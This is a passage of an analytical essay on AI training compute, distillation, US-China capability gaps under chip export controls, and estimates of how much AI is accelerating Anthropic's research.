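On 4 December 2026, Kaplan reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same day that many of the models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

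Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to fast algorithmic progress. As AI research becomes more productive, Kaplan thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if it put no limits on the pace of its research. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it.

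These statements are consistent, because Kaplan's figure is for single training runs and excludes the experiments behind them. It may also exclude compute that improved the model indirectly. For instance, if Anthropic uses one model to write training text for another, the compute used to write that text might not be counted in the second model's total.

Anthropic had a reason to publish the figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, and 机器之心 notes that Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 10^25 since June. But the disclosure doesn't look like an attempt to help Anthropic's campaign for chip controls, because small training runs complicate the argument that China must not get enough chips to train a frontier model.

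### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan was responding to Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on 22 November and proposed using it to set common limits on AI development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With the usual natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and 0.732 means about 48%.

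Kaplan answered with Anthropic's losses and with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On a comparable scale that Epoch AI uses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. 机器之心 gives these values from the charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
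| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. OpenAI also measured its losses on its own code.

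The table is more informative for comparing models from the same company. GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 was a larger model with a clearly lower loss than o3, but it scored 12 points lower. A limit on pretraining loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, which is one of Kaplan's objections to Pachocki's proposal. Similarly, in Anthropic's own list, the internal model of August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

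So a model's capability depends on more than its pretraining and the compute used for it. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, though, and a model that reasons at length needs more of it for every answer, so o3 isn't evidence that capability now takes little compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Labs were increasing reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same months, and Epoch AI couldn't separate their effects. The three measures also mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

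Pretraining has recently begun to matter more again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's figures as showing little change in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a big improvement up to GPT-6.2. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The change may be partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement explains the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

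Loss can fall because of better algorithms and data or because of larger training runs, and the loss curve alone doesn't distinguish between them. Anthropic's results are a little clearer and suggest that its algorithms and data improved. Its models' loss was flat at 0.279 from mid-2024 to February 2025 and had fallen to 0.237 by Fable 5.2, while most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. However, its training runs could have grown several-fold in that time without reaching 10^26 FLOP.

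### Whether the size of the final run still limits the frontier

A bigger final run would still produce a better model, if the estimate Ho and colleagues made from Llama models holds for newer ones. With their average value of k, ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 points of capability, roughly what the best models gained every eight months.

But leading labs don't seem to be making their runs as large as they can. Patel and Han report that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data, relative to their size, as would give the best model for the training compute. A lab trying to get the most out of its final run wouldn't do this. Labs do it to keep models small, so that they take less compute to run for customers and during reinforcement learning. For the same training compute, a model trained on 100 times as much data per parameter has a tenth of the parameters and uses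 about a tenth as much compute for each token it produces.

The size of Anthropic's final training run therefore seems to be a choice about how to divide its compute, and more chips would help mainly by giving it more compute to divide. This evidence comes from one company and covers most of its released models but none of the stronger models it has kept internal. A lab whose methods depend on very large runs might be in a different position.

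A follower may need more compute than the leader for the same result, because it may not have the leader's recipe. Harithas thought China could match clusters of about 100,000 chips. Such a cluster would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks at the per-chip speed assumed earlier. If the follower's recipe was a year behind and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the follower would need 6 × 10^26 FLOP for the same result, which would take between four and five months. The run would take more than two years if the recipe was two years behind.

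## DeepSeek and whether efficiency can make up for fewer chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. CSIS reports that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, and that only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many. High-frequency traders compete over billionths of a second, so the fund's engineers were already good at getting the most out of hardware when they turned to language models.

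### How V3 and R1 save compute

DeepSeek's language model V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters, but a small routing network selects only about 37 billion of them to process each token. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken about 18 times as much compute.

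Latent attention mainly saves memory while the model is running. As a language model generates text, it refers back to earlier tokens, and it keeps long lists of numbers about each one in the chip's memory to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation, these lists take up enough memory to limit how many users a chip can serve. V3 compresses each token's lists into one much shorter list, the "latent", and works from that.

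DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take up half the memory, and the H800 can multiply them about twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up over a long training run and ruin it, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps in higher precision.

DeepSeek used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. The model attempts each problem many times, and GRPO makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO saves compute because it doesn't need the second large model that older methods used to predict how well an attempt would turn out.

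American companies had already found some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them private, according to CSIS, but others were new. Researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, which refuted early claims that the results were Chinese propaganda.

### What the $6 million covers

Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, equivalent to running 2,000 of them for about two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

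The headline figure covers the final training run of V3. It leaves out the price of the chips, the hundreds of earlier experiments, the reinforcement learning that later produced R1, and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek was clear in its paper about what it had counted. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that CSIS cites, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the headline figure.

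SemiAnalysis thought that at least 10,000 of the chips were H100s, which Chinese companies have never been allowed to buy. Some Chinese news reports claimed that R1 was trained on them. CSIS thinks DeepSeek's account of V3 is plausible because many of the model's design choices suit chips with slow links, such as the H800.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Its estimate for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 resembled, is ten times higher, at 4 × 10^25. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure speculative because it depends on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. R1 also scores slightly lower than o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 139 against 143. The smaller o1-mini scores 137.

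### DeepSeek's models in 2026

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The American model closest to it in ability and price was GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek was therefore still competitive on cost, though by then it was competing with a small American model.

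Chinese chips have become more useful to DeepSeek since V3. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributed DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia to the small supply, lower quality and weaker software of Chinese chips. In December 2026 TechNode reported DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, one of its newer models. This traffic is inference; training is harder to move to a new chip because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks.

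### Two readings of DeepSeek's success

On one reading, efficiency has broken the link between chips and capability. The law professor Angela Zhang, whom CSIS quotes, argues that China's efficiency gains are a direct response to the export restrictions, so Washington has spurred the innovation it was trying to prevent. R1 seemed to support this view. It took perhaps a tenth of o1's compute, and Rhodium Group calculated that DeepSeek sold access to it for about 4% of o1's price. If a lab can do this, massive numbers of cutting-edge chips don't look like a prerequisite for competing. (The price is weaker evidence than the compute, since RAND notes that some analysts suspected DeepSeek of accepting thin profits.)

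RAND, CSIS and the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) reject the idea that efficiency can make up for fewer chips. They argue that DeepSeek followed an existing trend in efficiency, that it used chips bought before the controls or through gaps in them, and that it still wanted more chips. RAND points out that if the 2022 rules had worked as intended, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s. An H100 has 6.7 times the processing power of an H20. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result.

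Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check on the claim about the trend. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. V3 came out 21 months later and took about a sixth as much, which is almost exactly what we'd expect if the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.8-fold a year. But V3 was also a better model than GPT-4 (an updated version scores about 11 points higher on the ECI), so the real efficiency gain was more than sixfold. At the faster rate of sixfold a year, the expected fall over 21 months would be 23-fold. V3 was therefore probably ahead of the older 2.8-fold trend, but not necessarily ahead of the newer sixfold one.

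Zhang's claim about motive is harder to settle. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that the controls pushed DeepSeek's engineers to look for tricks, but adds that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would do better after giving up 90% of their compute. RAND similarly argues that if scarcity produced the best research, startups with few chips would lead the field. Both could be right even if the controls made Chinese labs more efficient than they would otherwise have been. The case for chip denial depends on whether that gain was worth more to the labs than the chips they lost, and Liang evidently didn't think it was.

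CSIS also thinks that without the controls, China could have overtaken the United States. That is speculation, but it shows why DeepSeek's success alone can't prove that the controls had no effect.

The Foundation for American Innovation compares DeepSeek's methods to an engine that goes ten times as far on the same fuel, which would make large oil reserves more valuable. That is true if the owner of the reserves can use the engine too. So the disagreement is about whether efficiency gains help the follower more than the leader.

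### Innovating faster

Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute might make up the difference. The lab could copy the leader's methods, learn from the leader's models, or find better methods first, and only the last could put it ahead of the leader.

A shortage of chips may encourage innovation. DeepSeek developed both latent attention and GRPO. A lab with few chips has a strong reason to try unusual designs, whereas a leading lab with an enormous training run loses more if such a design fails.

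Testing whether a new method still works at a larger scale takes a lot of compute. The most important innovations, including the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI admits that these discoveries may not have needed much compute. They may owe more to the people those companies could hire, but the leading labs still pay better. Either way, followers have no obvious advantage, and Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster.

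### Copying

AI advances can be copied quickly. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI first showed o1, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic idea within two weeks of the announcement. The copy isn't always as good, though. An academic imitation of AlphaFold 2 used roughly half as much compute but scored 80.3 on a standard test of protein structures, against 90.2 for the original.

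The leader can copy too. CSIS reports that DeepSeek described nearly all its methods in detail and that American companies were soon adapting them. Secret methods are harder to copy, so the exchange of published methods alone may even favour the Americans. Researchers also carry ideas in both directions when they change jobs. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps the follower enough to offset a tenfold gap.

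Some people would say this underrates copying. CSIS worries that AI could resemble the pharmaceutical industry without patents. A large company typically spends about $2.4 billion over 10 to 15 years to develop a new drug, while a generic manufacturer can make the same drug for a tiny fraction of that. If most of the cost of a frontier model goes to finding out what works, a follower that learns the answer can avoid most of that cost. Kaplan's disclosure about the size of Anthropic's training runs makes this worry more serious, because it suggests that the final run is a fairly modest part of Anthropic's spending.

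The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, adds that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because the leader has already shown which direction to go. On a benchmark index from the company Artificial Analysis, Chinese labs' scores had been rising faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, despite the Americans' advantages in compute, data and talent. But scaling01 also lists other explanations, including distillation, luck and tests that are easy to train for. MIRI's estimate that the compute needed to catch up falls 16- to 60-fold a year also suggests that catching up is easier, though distillation may help explain that fall too.

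The strongest reply to CSIS's analogy is that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend heavily on experiments, which they would hardly need to do if they could copy everything. Part of the disagreement is about what copying has to achieve. Epoch AI asks whether copying lets a lab with a tenth of the compute compete at the frontier, but a government that wants a lead of a year or more should worry even if copying only lets the follower stay within a few months of the leader.

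### Distillation

Distillation is the route that most clearly favours the follower, since the leader has no better model to learn from. Strictly, it means training a small "student" model on all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to possible next tokens. A rival normally sees only the teacher's answers, but training on those is now also called distillation.

DeepSeek showed how well it works by training several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1:

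| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. The 7-billion-parameter student does almost as well as R1 on MATH but much worse on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Distillation therefore saves much more compute for a narrow skill than for broad knowledge.

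The evidence is patchier for broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed too. People comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several but not close it. The follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, because learning to reason well in many settings takes practice as well as examples.

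American companies say that Chinese labs have distilled their models on a large scale. OpenAI told the New York Times in January 2025 that it had indications DeepSeek might have done so, and CSIS considers the evidence quite strong. DeepSeek's early models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT, but this isn't conclusive, since they could have learned to do so from the large amount of ChatGPT text on the web.

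Anthropic has made more specific accusations, which the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁瑞峰 recounts in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it described similar activity on a larger scale, which it has since tried to block. The Chinese companies haven't publicly confirmed all the details, and the figures don't show how much their models improved as a result.

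Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder sees some support for this in tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. K3 did well at ordinary programming but poorly at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of a different kind, it never took full control of its target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

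Distillation could produce this pattern, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with such attacks, which would leave few examples to copy. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking than into programming, so the results don't establish how much it relied on Claude.

### How long a tenfold gap lasts

A follower with the same methods as the leader but less compute will eventually match the leader's current model, after a delay called the capability lag, because its methods improve and it gets more chips.

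Suppose the leader has G times as much compute. Efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the follower's compute will have grown by g^t, and each FLOP will be worth a^t as much as today. It matches the leader's current model when these improvements multiply to G:

(a × g)^t = G

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

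t = ln G / (ln a + ln g)

For a tenfold gap, a sixfold yearly efficiency gain and no growth in compute, t = 2.30/1.79, or about 1.3 years. That is a little over 15 months. If the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year, the lag falls to about 9 months. Other rates from the literature give quite different results:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag if the follower's compute doesn't grow | Lag if it grows fourfold a year |
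|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 27 months | 11 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, denying chips has diminishing returns. With sixfold efficiency gains and fourfold growth in compute, widening the gap from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the lag, to about 17 months. The controls may also reduce g, which can matter as much as the gap itself.

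Fourfold growth a year may be too high to assume for many Chinese labs. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate from early 2025 that compute for AI in general was growing 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures for individual Chinese models show much slower growth over 2025. V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train in December 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 in November 2025, about a quarter more. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is an exception at a speculative 1.5 × 10^25. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and probably took much more compute than K2, so growth may have picked up in 2026.

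The formula also assumes that capability depends only on compute and efficiency, that an improvement saves the same share of compute in small and large runs, and that the follower gets every new method immediately. If the follower is always six months behind on methods, the 9-month lag becomes 12 months. Distillation shortens the lag. If it triples what the follower gets from its compute, the effective gap is 3.3-fold and the lag is between 4.5 and 8 months.

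The compute gap may also change. The leader's growth doesn't affect how long the follower needs to match today's model, but it does affect how long the follower needs to match the next one. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's twofold, the gap doubles every year. With efficiency gains of sixfold a year, this would add a little over three months to the lag each year.

### How far behind Chinese models are

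From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. The average is shorter than the 9 to 15 months that the formula gives for a tenfold gap in training compute at sixfold efficiency gains. This could be because Chinese labs were getting extra help from distillation, because catching up is more efficient than the sixfold rate implies, or because the compute gap was often less than tenfold.

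Estimates of how far DeepSeek trailed the American frontier in 2026 vary a lot with the choice of test. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained its model on those. On GPQA, a well-known public test, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

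K3 then seemed to close the gap. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, said the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

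For K3, scaling01's estimate was about 1.5 months using the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months using a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index came from agent tasks and short programming problems. The ECI is the better guide to general ability because it covers a wider range of tests and accounts for the difficulty of each.

Those figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3. The time China will need to match today's best American model is different if the leader has recently sped up. An estimate by scaling01, extrapolated from Moonshot's and Zhipu AI's earlier models, is that each company would need almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The formula also gives a forward-looking lag, so this estimate is the better one to compare it with. The estimate is close to the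 formula's result for fourfold growth, but both calculations are rough, so the agreement could be luck.

Other measurements from the first half of 2026 suggested that the gap was narrowing. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two models the institute named, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, are both Chinese.

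Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been about four months, or 8 points, behind the frontier on the ECI since January. A lag in months can shrink without the follower getting any closer in ability. According to Epoch AI, the frontier advanced by 14 points a year from September 2024, and at that speed an 8-point gap would be a lag of about seven months. If the frontier instead gains 8 points in four months, the same gap is a lag of only four months.

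By the end of the year the gap seemed to be widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested on 27 November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. On the latest Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. But Artificial Analysis had revised the index in late October, and the same model ranked fourth on the old version. 祁瑞峰 thinks the new version is fairer because it includes more private tests and realistic engineering work. If so, part of the gap already existed but didn't show up on the old index.

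The lag is similar on the ECI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166. That is 10.5 points above K3's preliminary score, or nine months of progress at 14 points a year. The real lag is probably shorter, because Moonshot has improved its model since that preliminary score and the frontier has been moving faster than 14 points a year.

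In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Stanford's AI Index had put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026). Percentages like these can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise. On the ECI, K3 is 6% below GPT-6 Astra, but even GPT-4, which is more than three years older, is only about 24% below Astra.

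All these comparisons use models that companies have announced, and American labs may be holding back better ones. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, and an internal model the company had in November outscored Fable 5.2. If American labs wait longer before releasing their best models, the published figures will understate how far behind Chinese labs are, and Chinese labs will have less to distil.

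## Compute for experiments and for AI that does AI research

A lab that is behind and can't copy a method has to discover it through experiments. Labs use more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released accounted for a minority of that. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which are much smaller, divide their compute similarly.

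Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At $2 per GPU-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million, or roughly 1% of that quarter's spending. Kaplan reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. Much of the $10 billion went to serving customers, but if even 25% went to research, that would pay for more than 20 such runs per quarter.

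### Why it takes compute to find better algorithms

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method will work, so a lab has to try it. Typically it trains two small models, one with the new method and one without, and compares them. Many methods fail this test, and the lab tries the rest on larger models before it risks using one in a final training run.

The larger tests take a lot of compute. A test at 1% of the scale of a 10^26 FLOP run uses 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy 1,000 chips for more than three weeks. Three or four such tests would take as much compute as the final run of DeepSeek's V3. A lab can't safely skip them, because Davidson notes that some innovations have little benefit at small scales, or even do harm, and help only in large runs. A lab with only enough compute for small tests might discard an idea that a lab with more compute would keep.

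Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research has a rough formula for how much experiment compute matters. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

which is the Cobb-Douglas form with slightly unequal weights. "Labour" here means how fast the researchers work, and "compute" means compute for experiments. If researchers work four times as fast, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Quadrupling experiment compute gives a factor of about 1.9, and doing both gives 4.

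By this formula, a lab with equally good researchers but a tenth of the experiment compute would discover new algorithms at about 35% of the leader's speed. The exponents are only Greenblatt's guess. Redwood Research also treats exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, as somewhat plausible, which would give a range from 20% to 50%.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses the same exponents to calculate the effect of compute growth alone. Compute is tripling every year, which raises the total input to research about 1.6-fold a year even if researchers get no faster.

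The main reply to the claim that algorithmic efficiency can replace chips is that some of that efficiency comes from experiments that ran on chips. This reply is much weaker when a lab copies a method from a paper, because the lab doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments behind the method.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI now does some AI research, and Anthropic let outsiders examine how much difference this makes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 11 weeks of work between mid-August and late October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined staffing, training compute, staff surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give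 it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold confidential details that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take some of the main conclusions on trust.

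METR estimated that Anthropic's score on AECI, its internal capabilities index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a slightly wider interval of about 1.3 to 3 for capabilities in general.

The result depends on the choice of data and method. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. This may be because Anthropic was partly catching up, because other labs have accelerated less, or because the other labs' best models are missing from the data. Anthropic's own acceleration looks larger when its unreleased models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so Lorica is unsure how well the finding applies to messier work.

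METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes contributing more in late 2025. It cited no decisive public evidence for this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

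Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt estimates that two thirds of progress normally comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). If experiment compute also grows as usual, researchers have to work about 5.3 times as fast to achieve this, according to Greenblatt's formula.

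Cotra uses similar reasoning to get a range of four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up close to that, of twelve times.

Earlier estimates were much lower. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the effect of Claude Mythos Preview was about 1.55 times. In July, Kwa estimated about 2.5 times, based on an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff were producing. AI may well have improved that quickly, but the newer figure could also be too high because experiment compute grew faster than usual as well.

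### How much of the acceleration came from compute

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so compute for testing them becomes more valuable. Anthropic would therefore have had a strong incentive to increase its research compute as its researchers became more productive.

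In Greenblatt's formula, a lab that doubles both its labour and its compute doubles its speed, since 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. This gives AI 44% of the acceleration (0.8 × 0.55) and compute 36% (0.8 × 0.45). The remaining 20% has other causes.

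The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the lab the same as the last. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument. A lab gets extra research compute by buying more chips or by taking them away from training and customers, and both may become more expensive as the lab adds more. Higher costs would lead Anthropic to add less compute, so more of the acceleration would be due to AI.

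If marginal cost rises in proportion to compute^ε, the lab's best response leaves AI with (0.55 + ε)/(1 + ε) of the 80%.

| Rise in marginal cost each time research compute doubles | Due to AI | Due to research compute | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| 2 times | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| 4 times | 68% | 12% | 20% |

The exponents matter about as much. With constant costs, AI accounts for 56% of the acceleration if the labour exponent is 0.7 and 24% if it is 0.3. Tadepalli argues against a very high labour exponent. Under this kind of formula, a lab that divides its budget sensibly spends on each input in proportion to its exponent, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that labs spend less on staff than on research compute.

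Barlark quotes one of the company's researchers, whom METR interviewed, as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code.

However, Anthropic would have had difficulty scaling up research compute as much as the calculation assumes. To explain a 2.5-fold rise in algorithmic progress, research compute would have had to reach, within a year or so, about 2.5 times the level that normal growth would have produced. Anthropic's total compute spending was already growing about fourfold a year, so research compute would have had to grow about tenfold. Anthropic would have had to move many chips from other uses or expand much faster than usual.

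If Anthropic made only half the adjustment on a logarithmic scale, AI's share would be 57% instead of 44%. Tadepalli doubts that labs are so slow to reallocate compute, since they pay close attention to how they use it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for the public to track. Figures for several dates would show whether research compute grew faster than normal.

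Part of the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli may be about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole speedup. But a rival that gets the same AI and no extra chips will get only part of it. If the leader's algorithmic progress speeds up 2.5-fold because research labor and compute both rose 2.5-fold, the rival's speeds up by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7.

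METR's failure to find a bottleneck doesn't contradict this. Barlark reports that METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute at Anthropic over the following twelve months, and that Tadepalli agrees because Anthropic can get more compute. A Chinese lab under export controls may not be able to.

### Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

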